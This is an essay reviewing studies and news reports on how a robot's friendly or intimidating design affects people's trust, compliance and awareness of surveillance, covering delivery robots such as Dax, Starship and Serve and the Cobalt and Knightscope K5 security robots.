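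Food does not always make people trust a robot. *Too good to be true* (2024) says in its title that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions, although 21 people in the experiment stole cookies from the robot. The Harvard robot was not offering its cookies to the people at the door, so they had less reason to suspect a trick.

Asking for help may itself make people less wary of a robot. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) is a field study of passers-by who helped a street robot when it was uncertain. Two participants said its vulnerability made it more approachable, and ten said they trusted it more. But both versions of the Harvard robot needed help with a door, so the request for help cannot explain the difference between them.

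*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest thing to a replication, at an office entrance in Ghent, Belgium. The researchers used Pepper, the humanoid robot from the Drexel experiment, whose large eyes make it look far more childlike than a Turtlebot. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured area. Pepper asked 20 people to hold the door; eight let it in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. When the researchers gave it a pizza box and put it at the entrance around lunchtime, staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters.

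Pepper's face was the same with and without the pizza, so it cannot explain the change. The pizza gave the robot an apparent job and, by filling its hands, gave people a reason to open the door. Wolfert and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and hunger or the time of day may have contributed. Pepper without the pizza did better than the plain Turtlebot did with lone people, but the buildings, staff and robots differed too much to attribute the difference to Pepper's friendly face.

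Other evidence also suggests that the effect of a robot's looks depends on what it is asking for. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) lists four experiments that varied how human a robot seemed and found no significant effect on whether people complied. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of a small Turtlebot and of TIAGo, a larger robot with a partly human form. When the robot offered to lead them out of a fire, 93% said they would follow TIAGo and 79% the Turtlebot. When the robot asked for their driving licence or other identification, 38% would have given it to the Turtlebot and 25% to TIAGo. One person thought the Turtlebot's shape looked trustworthy and was "easy to find cute".

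This is some evidence that a small, harmless-looking robot can have an advantage in getting personal information. But the participants only watched a video and said what they would do, and most said they would refuse either robot.

People also let human intruders in. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 airport report in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. They succeeded more often than even the cookie robot, although airports and dormitories are hardly comparable. Researchers would have to send a person with a box of cookies to the same doors to find out whether people are less careful with robots than with human strangers.

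The experiment had other weaknesses. Residents of the two dormitories knew each other, and some came back with friends to see the robot. The researchers moved between buildings and excluded about ten people who admitted they had heard of the experiment, but others may have kept quiet. An unfamiliar talking robot is also more entertaining than the hundredth delivery robot would be, so the rates might change as robots become common.

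### Following a robot that has already made mistakes

Other experiments have found a similar gap between people's doubts and their actions. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a room and then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit people had come in through.

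All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that two other people never left the room and that the researchers excluded another two. In further trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come.

A later experiment with a smoke alarm had a similar result. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) found that about 95% of participants followed a robot to a less familiar exit. But *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that when people in a simulation had to choose between a robot and a crowd running towards a different exit, most followed the crowd.

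As with the cookie robot, a label may have helped. Some participants in the first evacuation experiment told the researchers they had followed the robot because of its sign. Yet following a robot does not prove that someone trusts it. Weerawardhana and colleagues point out that Robinette's team asked participants whether their decision to follow the robot showed that they trusted it. The question may have prompted participants to say yes and hidden other reasons for following it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some that the researchers considered. People may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

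*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) showed more clearly, in a home, that trust and compliance don't always go together. Forty people each visited a house where a friend was supposedly late for lunch and had left a robot to receive them. For some, the robot worked properly. For others, it drove the wrong way and carried out the wrong commands. The robot then asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, logging in with a password it gave them.

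Pagliarani and colleagues cite this experiment, in which people obeyed a malfunctioning robot despite trusting it less. The kind of request, including whether people could undo the result, mattered more than the robot's faults.

Later papers disagree about whether participants invaded the friend's privacy. Booth and colleagues write that nobody carried out the tasks that breached digital privacy, but *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), by the researchers who ran the experiment, says that people followed instructions which, within the scenario, led to "damaged property and breaches of privacy". Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, a press release about the experiment, says that almost 90% of participants followed the robot's instructions, and lists logging into a password-protected laptop among them. Booth and colleagues' summary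 therefore appears to be wrong, and the experiment offers no evidence that people are more careful with someone's data than with their pot plant.

When Salem's team asked participants to explain their actions, 26 of the 40 gave reasons such as just following instructions. Eight said they would not normally have acted that way or mentioned that they were in an experiment. The Harvard experiment has an advantage here because its participants had not volunteered for anything before they met the robot. They had no researcher to please and could simply walk past.

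### When people held back

A smaller experiment shows that people do not always do what a robot prompts them to do. In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022), Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues asked students in a university library in Reno, Nevada, to follow a robot and deliver the packages it carried. On one route, the robot stopped at an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

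This robot communicated only with sounds, so people may not have realised that it needed the door opened. One participant reasoned, "An Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door." The students could also easily have left the package on the floor instead.

The robot also stopped outside a common room that seemed private. When the packages had no labels, only 2 of 11 people on their own took one inside, while both groups did. When each package was labeled with its destination, 5 of 7 people on their own went in. As in the dormitory, a clear purpose made people more willing to cross a boundary. But the labels in the library were genuine, while Robot Grub did not exist. A clear purpose can therefore make people's trust more or less accurate, depending on whether the purpose is true.

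On another route, Washburn and colleagues compared a robot that only made sounds with one that also spoke. Six of 14 individuals or groups noticed an emergency exit right beside them when the robot used sounds, and none of 6 did when it spoke. People also agreed less that the speaking robot was remote-controlled (2.25 out of 5, against 3.41 for the other robot), although a person was controlling both. Only eight people rated the speaking version, and both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a more engaging robot can make people less attentive to their surroundings and less likely to suspect that someone is operating it.

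## Delivery robots with and without an expressive head

The delivery robots at Harvard and in Reno were part of experiments, but companies now run such robots on city sidewalks every day, and most people who pass one have not ordered anything from it. Some of the robots are plain boxes, while others have animated eyes or a head that nods. In *To Smile or Not to Smile*, Schneider, Billah and Fitter tested whether a more expressive robot changes people's views on safety, privacy and blame, as well as how much they like it.

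### The Dax and Starship survey

Researchers at Oregon State University recruited 100 people online and randomly assigned each to see one of two robots. Fifty saw Starship, a white six-wheeled box about 60 centimetres across that makes deliveries on more than 30 American campuses. The other 50 saw Dax, which is taller and has a head on a jointed neck. Dax can nod or shake its head, and lights on its face form animated eyes, including heart-shaped ones.

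Each participant saw a photograph and three short videos. When someone got in the robot's way, Dax shook its head, while Starship swerved and sped up to get past. After a delivery, Dax made contented noises and Starship said, "Dude, I'll catch you on the flip side."

| Response | Stronger for | p |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seems warm | Dax | 0.012 |
| Robot seems competent | Dax | 0.039 |
| Robot causes discomfort | No significant difference | 0.193 |
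| Robot can manipulate people socially | Dax | 0.023 |
| Robot cannot harm anyone unless programmed to | Dax | 0.024 |
| Operator should delete saved personal data | Dax | 0.013 |
| Operator should explain what data it collects | Starship | 0.020 |
| Would help the robot after it collided with them | Dax | 0.014 |
| Would do nothing if people harassed the robot | Starship | 0.017 |

The paper gives effect sizes of 2.497 for warmth and 2.138 for competence and labels them Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If d were 2.5, someone who saw Dax would give a higher warmth rating than someone who saw Starship about 96% of the time, and the p value would be far below 0.001. The figures look like t statistics instead. With 50 people in each group, d is t multiplied by √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2, which gives about 0.5 for warmth and 0.4 for competence. If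 those figures are t statistics, the person who saw Dax would give the higher warmth rating about 64% of the time, a moderate difference about as large as the effect of round eyes on trust in the Sheffield experiment.

The survey compared two whole robots, so it cannot show how much the head contributed. Dax and Starship also differ in height, shape and sound, and they behaved differently in the videos. A robot that speeds up to get around a pedestrian may seem colder and more dangerous than one that stops and shakes its head, regardless of how they look.

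Some of the smaller results may be due to chance. Participants ranked 11 concerns and answered 10 questions with yes, no or maybe, which makes 21 comparisons between the robots. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In one of the five, participants were more concerned about noise from Dax, whose drawer rattled in the delivery video. The paper prints the p value for this result as 0.447, but the effect size implies 0.047.

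### Physically safer, socially riskier

People who saw Dax were more likely than those who saw Starship to think the robot could harm someone only if programmed to. But they were also more likely to think it could manipulate people, which none of the 50 people who saw Starship thought.

The belief about harm is probably wrong for any sidewalk robot. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), Li Gordon-Washington says a robot hit her from behind at a street corner. Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site, mentions several robots that crashed through glass bus stop walls in Chicago. Other companies made those robots, and Dax may be safer, but nobody had to program them to cause harm. If Dax's manner made people more confident that it could not hurt anyone by accident, it made their beliefs less accurate. The suspicion of manipulation is more justified,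 since heart-shaped eyes have little purpose except to affect how people feel.

Dax also attracted more sympathy. When participants imagined that the robot had run into them and caused a minor injury, the share who said they would help it was 16 percentage points higher for Dax than for Starship. The reported effect size fits about 10 people out of 50 for Dax and 2 for Starship, so most people in both groups would probably not have helped. When Schneider and colleagues asked who was liable for the collision, the answers did not differ significantly between the robots, although a survey of this size could have missed a small difference.

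### A head that shows the camera

On privacy, participants ranked five demands of the robot's operator by importance. Those who saw Dax ranked the deletion of personal data higher than those who saw Starship, who gave a higher rank to a clear account of what the company collects. A ranking measures only relative importance, so the two groups had different priorities, but neither was necessarily more worried overall.

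Schneider and colleagues think the cameras explain the difference. Dax has an obvious camera in its head, which may have made people self-conscious about the footage. Starship's cameras are less conspicuous, so people may have wondered what it records. If this is right, an expressive head makes the robot seem warmer but also gives people an accurate clue that it is filming, so they can move on to asking what happens to the recordings. A friendly design that hid the lens would still make the robot seem warmer, but people would lose that clue.

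The explanation is plausible, but the survey offers little direct support for it. People were not asked whether they had noticed a camera, only whether the robot could take compromising photos or videos and how much it mattered that the robot might film them without permission. A more noticeable camera should have affected these answers most, but neither differed significantly between Dax and Starship.

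Eyes could also mislead people about where a robot is looking. According to Starship's public help page, *What can we help you with?*, each of the company's robots has twelve cameras. If a robot had a face at the front and cameras all round, someone standing behind it might feel unobserved.

Some differences in people's concerns were related to their backgrounds rather than to the robots. People with extensive experience in science or engineering were less concerned about what the companies collect. Black participants ranked data deletion higher than white participants did, which Schneider and colleagues connect with a history of discriminatory surveillance. The survey included only 17 Black participants, but the result suggests that people's vigilance depends partly on what they or their communities experienced before they met the robot.

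### What sidewalk robots record and keep

The survey did not check people's answers against the facts, so it did not measure calibration. But in earlier interviews about Starship, the Oregon State team had found significant misunderstandings about what the robots collect and store. Starship was the plainer of the two robots, so people can misunderstand what a robot records even when it has no expressive head.

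The companies' own documents are the main evidence about what the robots do. Starship says that remote staff see only a low-resolution feed, which the company obscures further to hide people's identities, and that the robot usually keeps high-resolution images very briefly before discarding them. Avride, whose robots deliver for Uber Eats in Philadelphia, says in its *Privacy Policy* that by default it blurs faces in outward-facing video it intends to store, but that remote operators may watch live video when they need to.

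Serve Robotics, which operates in Los Angeles, Chicago and elsewhere, probably collects more data than passers-by would guess. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists video, audio, location data and patterns of pedestrian movement. The company uses this data to steer the robots, protect them from theft and defend itself after accidents, and also to train AI models and report on how people move around cities. It gives no fixed date for deleting recordings, and how long it keeps them depends on possible legal claims, the law and its contracts with delivery partners.

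Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy*, a shorter public page, gives a narrower impression of what the company collects, promising "only what we need to navigate safely". The page also advertises robots with "no human safety driver in the loop", while the privacy notice's Australian supplement explains that people supervise the robots remotely and can intervene. Staff or contractors in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia may receive personal information from Australia for work that includes teleoperation.

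Serve also says in the supplement that its robots' microphones in Australia record only when particular events trigger them, that it does not use facial recognition there, and that each robot carries a visible notice with a QR code. If this is accurate, someone who thinks the robot recognises every face and records every conversation is overestimating it.

### Serve's footage and the Los Angeles police

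In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, a 404 Media article based on emails from a public records request, reports that a Serve employee sent the police a video from the robot in March. The emails identify the employee as the robot's remote driver. In July, the company uploaded footage in response to a subpoena. According to Serve, the police had asked for the video before the company deleted it, and the case ended in convictions.

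A company that gives the police a recording of an attempted theft acts much like a shop with a security camera. Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (2023) reports a police statement that delivery companies provided footage only when they were themselves victims of a crime. The case shows that a meal-delivery robot could produce evidence for a criminal case, and that its owner had no published rule on how long it kept the video. It does not show that the police used the robots to watch a neighbourhood.

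Serve's publicity made the incident sound less serious than it was. In a blog post, the chief executive joked about a "bot-napping" and promised not to use the robots for surveillance. As 404 Media points out, he mentioned that the company had informed the police, but not that it had given them footage. Publicity is part of friendly design, and this cheerful post left out a fact people needed in order to judge what the robot could do. No one surveyed residents, so it is unclear whether the post changed what anyone believed.

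Serve is more open about this use in its current notice. It warns that the police may obtain video, audio and location data, and promises to provide them only in response to valid legal process. But a more general clause allows it to share information to protect its own rights or property, which could cover a case like the March email.

In *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*, Heather (2026) reports the latest dispute, in which two male customers filed separate class-action lawsuits in Chicago on October 9, 2026, one against Serve and the other against its competitor Coco. They allege that cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, scanned their faces and hands without consent as they collected their orders. According to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*, neither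 man had asked for a robot to deliver his food. Both companies deny the allegations. The robots have to detect people's bodies to avoid hitting them, so the cases may depend largely on what the companies extract from those measurements and keep. The lawsuits are evidence that the robots are under closer scrutiny, but they are not evidence of a hidden capability until a court decides.

### Animated eyes in Philadelphia

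Avride's robots began delivering for Uber Eats in Philadelphia on March 10, 2026. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) describes them as just under three feet tall, with animated eyes and a small flag. Within three weeks, people had sat on the robots and covered them in graffiti. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *It's hitchBOT all over again* (2026) reports that 18 days after the launch, someone kicked a robot over. The headline refers to a hitchhiking robot that was decapitated in the city in 2015.

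The animated eyes did not guarantee acceptance, but we can't tell from the attacks whether they helped, because Avride did not run the same robots without eyes. Attacks were also rare compared with deliveries. The state's transport department estimated that Avride had eight robots in the city before an expansion in June, and the company reported an average of 10 trips per robot per day. At that rate, the robots would have made almost 1,700 trips in the first three weeks, although the early pace may have been slower and many kicks probably went unfilmed.

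In *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia*, Byrne (2026) cites Philip Dames, a mechanical engineer at Temple University, as saying that most people barely looked at the robots. This indifference may matter more for vigilance than the vandalism does, though neither ignoring a robot nor kicking it teaches people anything about its cameras. Byrne's November article is mainly about an artist's attempt to improve people's relations with delivery robots by introducing a much friendlier robot, Orifice the Awebot, which has blond hair, blue eyes and a lolling tongue. No one has yet measured whether it has made people kinder to the delivery robots.

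Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist at Temple, tested the question more directly in her doctoral research. She told Billy Penn that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human design features as one without them. The prospect of $100 influenced them more than a malfunction that might have made the robot seem to deserve a kick. She adds in Temple Now (2026), the university's news service, that people may call kicking a robot wrong and still do it for the money. Her findings do not necessarily contradict the Oregon survey, in which fewer people would have ignored the harassment of Dax, because participants there imagined seeing someone else attack a robot and were not offered money to attack it themselves.

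Opposition to a robot can also have little to do with its appearance. Police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she blocked one of the Philadelphia robots on October 14. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that she had made a habit of standing in front of them. According to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026), she was protesting against the loss of delivery jobs. A cuter face would not address that objection, and she could hold it even if she understood exactly what the robot can do.

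People who want closer oversight also need somewhere to take their complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after the robot bumped into Gordon-Washington, she called around, but nobody seemed to know which government agency was responsible, if any was. In October, Avride announced it would expand to more delivery services in the city.

Chicago residents have had more success. In late 2025, Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* called the machines "cute boxes on wheels" but reported that some residents considered them a safety hazard. According to Popular Science, the city created a category for robot complaints on its 311 helpline, an alderman temporarily banned Serve and Coco from his ward, and more than 3,600 people signed a petition for a citywide ban. Most of this scrutiny came from crashes and blocked sidewalks, which anyone can notice without knowing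 what a robot records. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that Chicago has about 100 robots and that the pilot programme will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. The council will therefore have a chance to ask what the robots record, even if residents complain only about crashes.

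## Two designs for security patrol robots: Cobalt and Knightscope

Delivery robots film people to get past them, but security robots are there to watch people, so their makers have to decide how much the robots should look like guards. Two American companies made opposite choices. Cobalt Robotics covered its office robot in fabric so that employees would feel at ease around it, while Knightscope made its K5 big and bright so that people would notice it and behave. If friendly design weakens vigilance, we would expect people to know less about what the Cobalt robot records than about what the K5 records, and institutions to ask fewer questions about it. No one seems to have tested the two robots side by side, but there is evidence on parts of the comparison.

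### What a guard should look like

Cobalt introduced its robot in 2017. Yves Béhar, whose studio Fuseproject designed it, wanted a "stark contrast to the Hollywood dystopian Robocop", according to Dezeen's *Yves Béhar creates unthreatening design for Cobalt security robot*. He made the robot match the office furniture rather than give it a humanoid personality. It is 5 feet 1 inch (155 cm) tall, the height of a standard cubicle. Erik Schluntz, a Cobalt co-founder, said in Robotics and Automation News' *Webcast* that if the robot scared people, "it wasn't doing its job", even if it also scared away criminals.

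This made commercial sense because Cobalt sold its service to employers, whose staff might meet the robot every week, and the company considered cultural acceptance the biggest barrier to having more robots. MIT Technology Review reported at the launch that the robots would patrol mostly at night and on weekends and call in a human operator when they detected an intruder. The founders hoped the robots would later work in the daytime too, guiding visitors to conference rooms. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes office security robots that tell jokes.

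Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, wants criminals to see the company's K5 robot and go elsewhere. In Donaldson's *In safe hands*, a profile of the robot, Li compares it to a marked police car parked in a high-risk area and talks about the psychological effect of "a 5 ft tall, 400 lb machine… with strobe lights flashing". The K5 has a top speed of about 5 km/h, so it could not keep up with anyone who ran.

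Li also wants the public to trust the K5. He says he will never arm it, blames people's unease on fictional robots, and expects the unease to fade as people learn what the machine does. Knightscope has also tried humour. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* recalls that when a K5 fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., in 2017, the company posted a joke about robots not being able to take a dip in hot weather. Some of the fear comes from real incidents, though. In 2016, a K5 rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. Knightscope apologised for a "freakish accident" and said the boy had run backwards into the robot.

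People disagree about how the K5 looks. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an article about its surveillance functions, calls Knightscope's robots cute. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mentions reports that women passengers and security staff at LaGuardia airport found them creepy. A design meant to deter, like one meant to seem friendly, can therefore fail to make the intended impression.

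### What each robot can sense, store and match

The table combines the makers' descriptions, press reports and, for the K5, records that the city of Huntington Park, California, released about the robot it leased. Some functions may differ between models and customers.

| Function | Cobalt's office robot | Knightscope's K5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 360-degree and depth cameras | Four wide-angle HD cameras |
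| Sound | Microphones; detects breaking glass and people calling out | Four microphones with live audio |
| Heat | Thermal cameras | One thermal camera |
| Identification | Reads employee badges | Matches faces and number plates against police lists; identifies phones (Huntington Park) |
| Remote staff | Can patrol through the robot and speak to people on its screen | Can watch live video, redirect the robot and speak through it |
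| Storage | At launch, started recording when there was an incident | Kept data for two weeks (Huntington Park) |
| Weapons | None | None |

The fabric on Cobalt's robot gives few clues about the sensors beneath it, but the robot also has a large screen on which a remote specialist can appear. An employee who sees the screen can correctly guess that there is a person behind the robot, which many people in the Harvard experiment failed to realise. The employee may still assume that the specialist is there only when someone calls. But Cobalt Robotics told applicants in a job advertisement, *Robot Operations Specialist*, that they would "actively patrol customer locations".

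The K5's cameras sit near the top of its head, at roughly eye level, where they can capture people's faces more easily. Someone who notices the cameras will know that the robot films, but can't tell from them or from the strobe lights whether software compares the video with a list of wanted people, or whether the robot is logging nearby phones.

Accounts differ on whether the K5 can match faces and read license plates. Huntington Park's records, released in 2019, described both as functions of the robot. In a later profile, Donaldson discusses both under future integrations and says that face recognition is available in a stationary Knightscope product. The records included a company slideshow, which may have overstated what the robot could do, or Knightscope may have offered different functions to different clients. In either case, two K5s that look identical could treat a passer-by's face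 very differently.

### What people expect a security robot to do

Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020. They asked about robots in general and then about security robots, and showed participants photos digitally edited to include a K5 in an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. None reported having knowingly met a security robot.

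Between them, participants thought such a robot might have cameras, record sound, sense temperature, recognise faces, interact with nearby phones, detect substances, scan for weapons, and carry a taser or a gun. Most of the surveillance functions match the K5 described in Huntington Park's records. As a group, then, participants did not underestimate the robot's surveillance, and their clearest mistake was fearing that it might be armed.

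Participants' suspicions may have had little to do with the robot's shell. The interviewers had told them it was a security robot, and participants mentioned *RoboCop* and news about face recognition in China. Marcu and colleagues don't report how many people named each function, so one well-informed person could have named several of them. The study had no friendlier robot for comparison, and the researchers say people might have reacted differently to a small, cute one.

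The K5's appearance influenced some judgments. One woman said she would feel "pretty comfortable" around it because it looked expensive and well made, so it would probably do its job well, although looking well made is weak evidence of reliability. She also found its size intimidating in a quiet shopping centre.

Participants were much less sure who controlled the robot. Some imagined it making its own decisions and worried about errors, while others imagined a human operator and worried about the operator's motives. They disagreed about whether a government or a company would be more trustworthy. Not knowing who was in control made them more uneasy, and they wanted to be told in advance how much the robot did by itself.

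Some women said that a robot would make them feel safer than a human guard in places like a dark parking lot, because it would not harass or grope them. Neither company's robot has hands, so they were probably right that it would not grope them. But a remote operator can watch a woman through a robot, and people who think of it as a machine with no intentions may forget that the operator is there.

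The sample had no Black participants and nobody over 64, and the interviews took place during protests against police violence. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of beliefs people hold than of how common each belief is.

Other research that Marcu and colleagues review also supports the worry about friendly design. Lee and colleagues found that people did not know what types of sensors a robot had. Vitale and colleagues found that people had fewer privacy concerns about a humanoid robot than about a kiosk that collected the same data.

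### A mild-looking robot guards some snacks

Guy Hoffman and his colleagues tested whether a robot's presence makes people more honest. In their laboratory experiment (Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2015), a robot in the room reduced cheating about as much as a person did, although people who cheated felt less guilty in front of the robot. *Let's Be Honest* (Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar test the team then ran in a university's student commons.

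Researchers put a tray of sweets on a table with a sign that read "Reserved". In some sessions nobody sat beside the table, in others a researcher sat there reading, and in the rest a tall, slender robot stood there. A tablet on its jointed head showed two eyes that blinked and looked around at random. The robot did not speak or react to anyone.

Of the people who came within two metres of the table, 72% looked at the setup when the robot was there, 45% when the person was there and 34% when nobody was. The next table shows how many of those who looked took a snack in each session.

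| Observer | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 of 28 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 58 | 9 of 106 (8%) |
| Person | 1 of 29 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 38 | 2 of 95 (2%) |
| Robot | 0 of 61 | 2 of 56 | 13 of 102 | 15 of 219 (7%) |

Forlizzi and colleagues concluded that the robot failed to prevent theft. The totals support this, but 13 of the robot's 15 thefts happened in one session. In the other two sessions, only 2 of the 117 people who looked took anything, a rate as low as when a person was watching. People sometimes took a snack after seeing someone else do it, so a few bold students may account for many of those 13 thefts. The researchers reported no significance tests because so few people took snacks.

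The remarks they overheard are more informative. One passer-by said, "Did he just blink? That's cute… awww." A student told a friend, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could take a cookie," and another had a friend turn the robot around before he took one. The students were right that this robot would do nothing, but a hidden camera was recording them and a researcher was watching from several metres away. Turning a Cobalt robot or a K5 around would also be useless, because both film in every direction.

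Hoffman told ZME Science that the difference seemed to come from being judged rather than monitored. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University who was not on the team, thought people doubted that the robot could object or report them. If Hoffman is right, a robot has to seem like a social peer to deter anyone, whereas Scheutz's explanation suggests it might be enough for people to know that a guard is watching through the camera.

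### Comfort and deterrence

A security robot can deter thieves only if they believe it will notice a theft and someone will respond, and it can put employees at ease only if they believe it won't hurt or harass them. One robot could do both, for example with a mild shape, obvious cameras and a sign saying that a guard is watching. But if designers put employees at ease by hiding the cameras or making the robot seem playful, they also weaken the beliefs that deter thieves.

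Some experimental evidence supports this. In a doctoral thesis on robots and dishonesty, Petisca found that a robot that only gazed at people reduced cheating, while one that made small talk did not. But a guard may not need to be menacing. Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment by Agrawal and Williams in which seeing a security robot as aggressive made little difference to whether people followed its directions. In another, by Inbar and colleagues, people found polite guard robots friendlier, fairer and less intimidating. Friendly chat may therefore undermine a guard's authority more than good manners do.

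Dax, the delivery robot with heart-shaped eyes, has also worked as a guard. At a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, one of these robots ordered Adam Pioth to "leave the premises". He outwitted it, and his video went viral. Pioth visited the robots often, and when they disappeared he wrote, "Goodbye my friend." This is only one man's reaction, but a guard robot does little to deter trespassers if they come back to visit it.

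In 2026, the same company's robots patrolled a parking garage in Salem, Oregon, for three months, recording number plates and sharing data with the police. Someone who knew Dax only from meal deliveries would have had an outdated idea of its purpose.

The trade-off also affects what a maker wants people to believe. A company that sells comfort has little reason to draw attention to its robot's cameras, while a company that sells deterrence wants people to notice them, so passers-by may better understand that its robot is filming them. But the company selling deterrence also benefits if people overestimate the robot's ability to respond, which can harm someone who needs help.

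### Huntington Park's "RoboCop"

In November 2018, Huntington Park agreed to pay $240,000 to lease a K5 for three years. The police introduced it in June 2019 and named it "HP RoboCop", after the film character that Béhar had not wanted Cobalt's robot to resemble. It patrolled a park that, according to Knightscope, hosted an after-school programme, activities for seniors and a weekly farmers' market. The robot played recorded messages to visitors, and NBC's *Today* show ran a segment about it.

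JPat Brown, a journalist at MuckRock, a website that helps people request government documents, asked for records about the robot. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* says they were released in the summer of the robot's debut. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new "RoboCop" stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* reported that police could also put individuals on a blacklist. According to the documents, which FindLaw quotes, the robot could check up to 300 number plates a minute and identify smartphones within range by their network addresses. *What the Watchbot Sees*, which summarises documents that the website OneZero obtained, says the company's slideshow explained how to use the phone data to track individuals.

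These records show what the police had bought or what Knightscope had offered them, but not how often the police used each function. They also don't show what park visitors believed, because nobody surveyed the visitors. Marcu's participants suspected that security robots could interact with phones, but they were being interviewed about robots, and someone taking a child to the park had less reason to think about it.

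A different misunderstanding came to light that October. The robot had an emergency button and a large "police" label, and according to Bitdefender, people believed they could use it to report incidents. When a woman ran to it to report a crime in progress, it failed to act. One of Marcu's participants had also assumed that a security robot would have a button to summon the police faster. According to Donaldson's specifications for a later K5, its button calls a number chosen by the client. The woman overtrusted the robot in the ordinary sense, probably because it had an official label and was a conspicuous guard, not because of a soft fabric cover.

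The robot's appearance probably did not delay scrutiny here. Brown obtained the records within about two months of its debut, and the publicity that made it a local attraction may have helped interest him. By then, about nine months had passed since the city agreed to the lease, but the people who could have asked questions earlier were officials, who had the company's presentation and did not need to judge the robot by its appearance.

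The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised police robots in a January 2021 article, Guariglia's *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They're a Privacy Disaster Waiting to Happen*. The title suggests that the robots' novelty distracts people from surveillance. Films lead people to expect a police robot with guns for arms, Guariglia writes, but the real one is "a robot snitch that looks like a rolling trash can" and calls the police on people who seem suspicious. He points out that such a call can also be deadly, so even an unarmed robot can be dangerous. False face recognition matches add to the danger. Quartz, reporting on the Huntington Park records, noted that the FBI's face recognition was reportedly wrong in about 15% of cases and misidentified Black people more often than white people.

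His argument complicates Li's hope that education will calm the public. Learning that the K5 has no weapons should reduce one fear, but people who also learn about its blacklists and phone tracking could reasonably become more worried about those. A campaign that mentioned only the lack of weapons would make people more comfortable but leave them only partly informed.

Despite all this, Huntington Park kept renewing the lease and, by Donaldson's account, signed up for a sixth year. According to paid content about Knightscope in National Geographic, crime reports at a park fell by 46% and arrests rose by 27% after a robot arrived in 2019. Without figures from similar parks that had no robot, it is impossible to know how much of the change was due to the K5, especially if the period included the pandemic.

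### Why other trials ended

In an investigation published with 404 Media in August 2026, Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. The count depends partly on news coverage, which may have missed robots that patrol private sites without incident.

In the best-known trial, New York Mayor Eric Adams deployed a K5 in 2023 to patrol the Times Square subway station overnight. The city did not renew the trial when it expired in 2024, and by the end the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty storefront. City leaders did not answer Proof News' questions about why the trial ended, so it is unclear whether the reason was privacy concerns, poor performance or something else.

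Elsewhere, officials mostly talked about performance or money. San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and turned down a $21,000 lease after the robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and navigate. Dublin, Ohio, retired its K5, nicknamed DubBot, in May 2026, less than ten months into a two-year pilot. *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that the city had spent more than $67,000. A spokeswoman said the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". Salem cited a lack of funding.

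A robot can deter crime without leading to an arrest, so Dublin's zero arrests are weak evidence of failure. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, nevertheless calls such robots "security theater". As with the delivery robots in Chicago, most of the complaints were about easily noticed faults. But New York's police returned a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance, so a contract can end for reasons other than performance.

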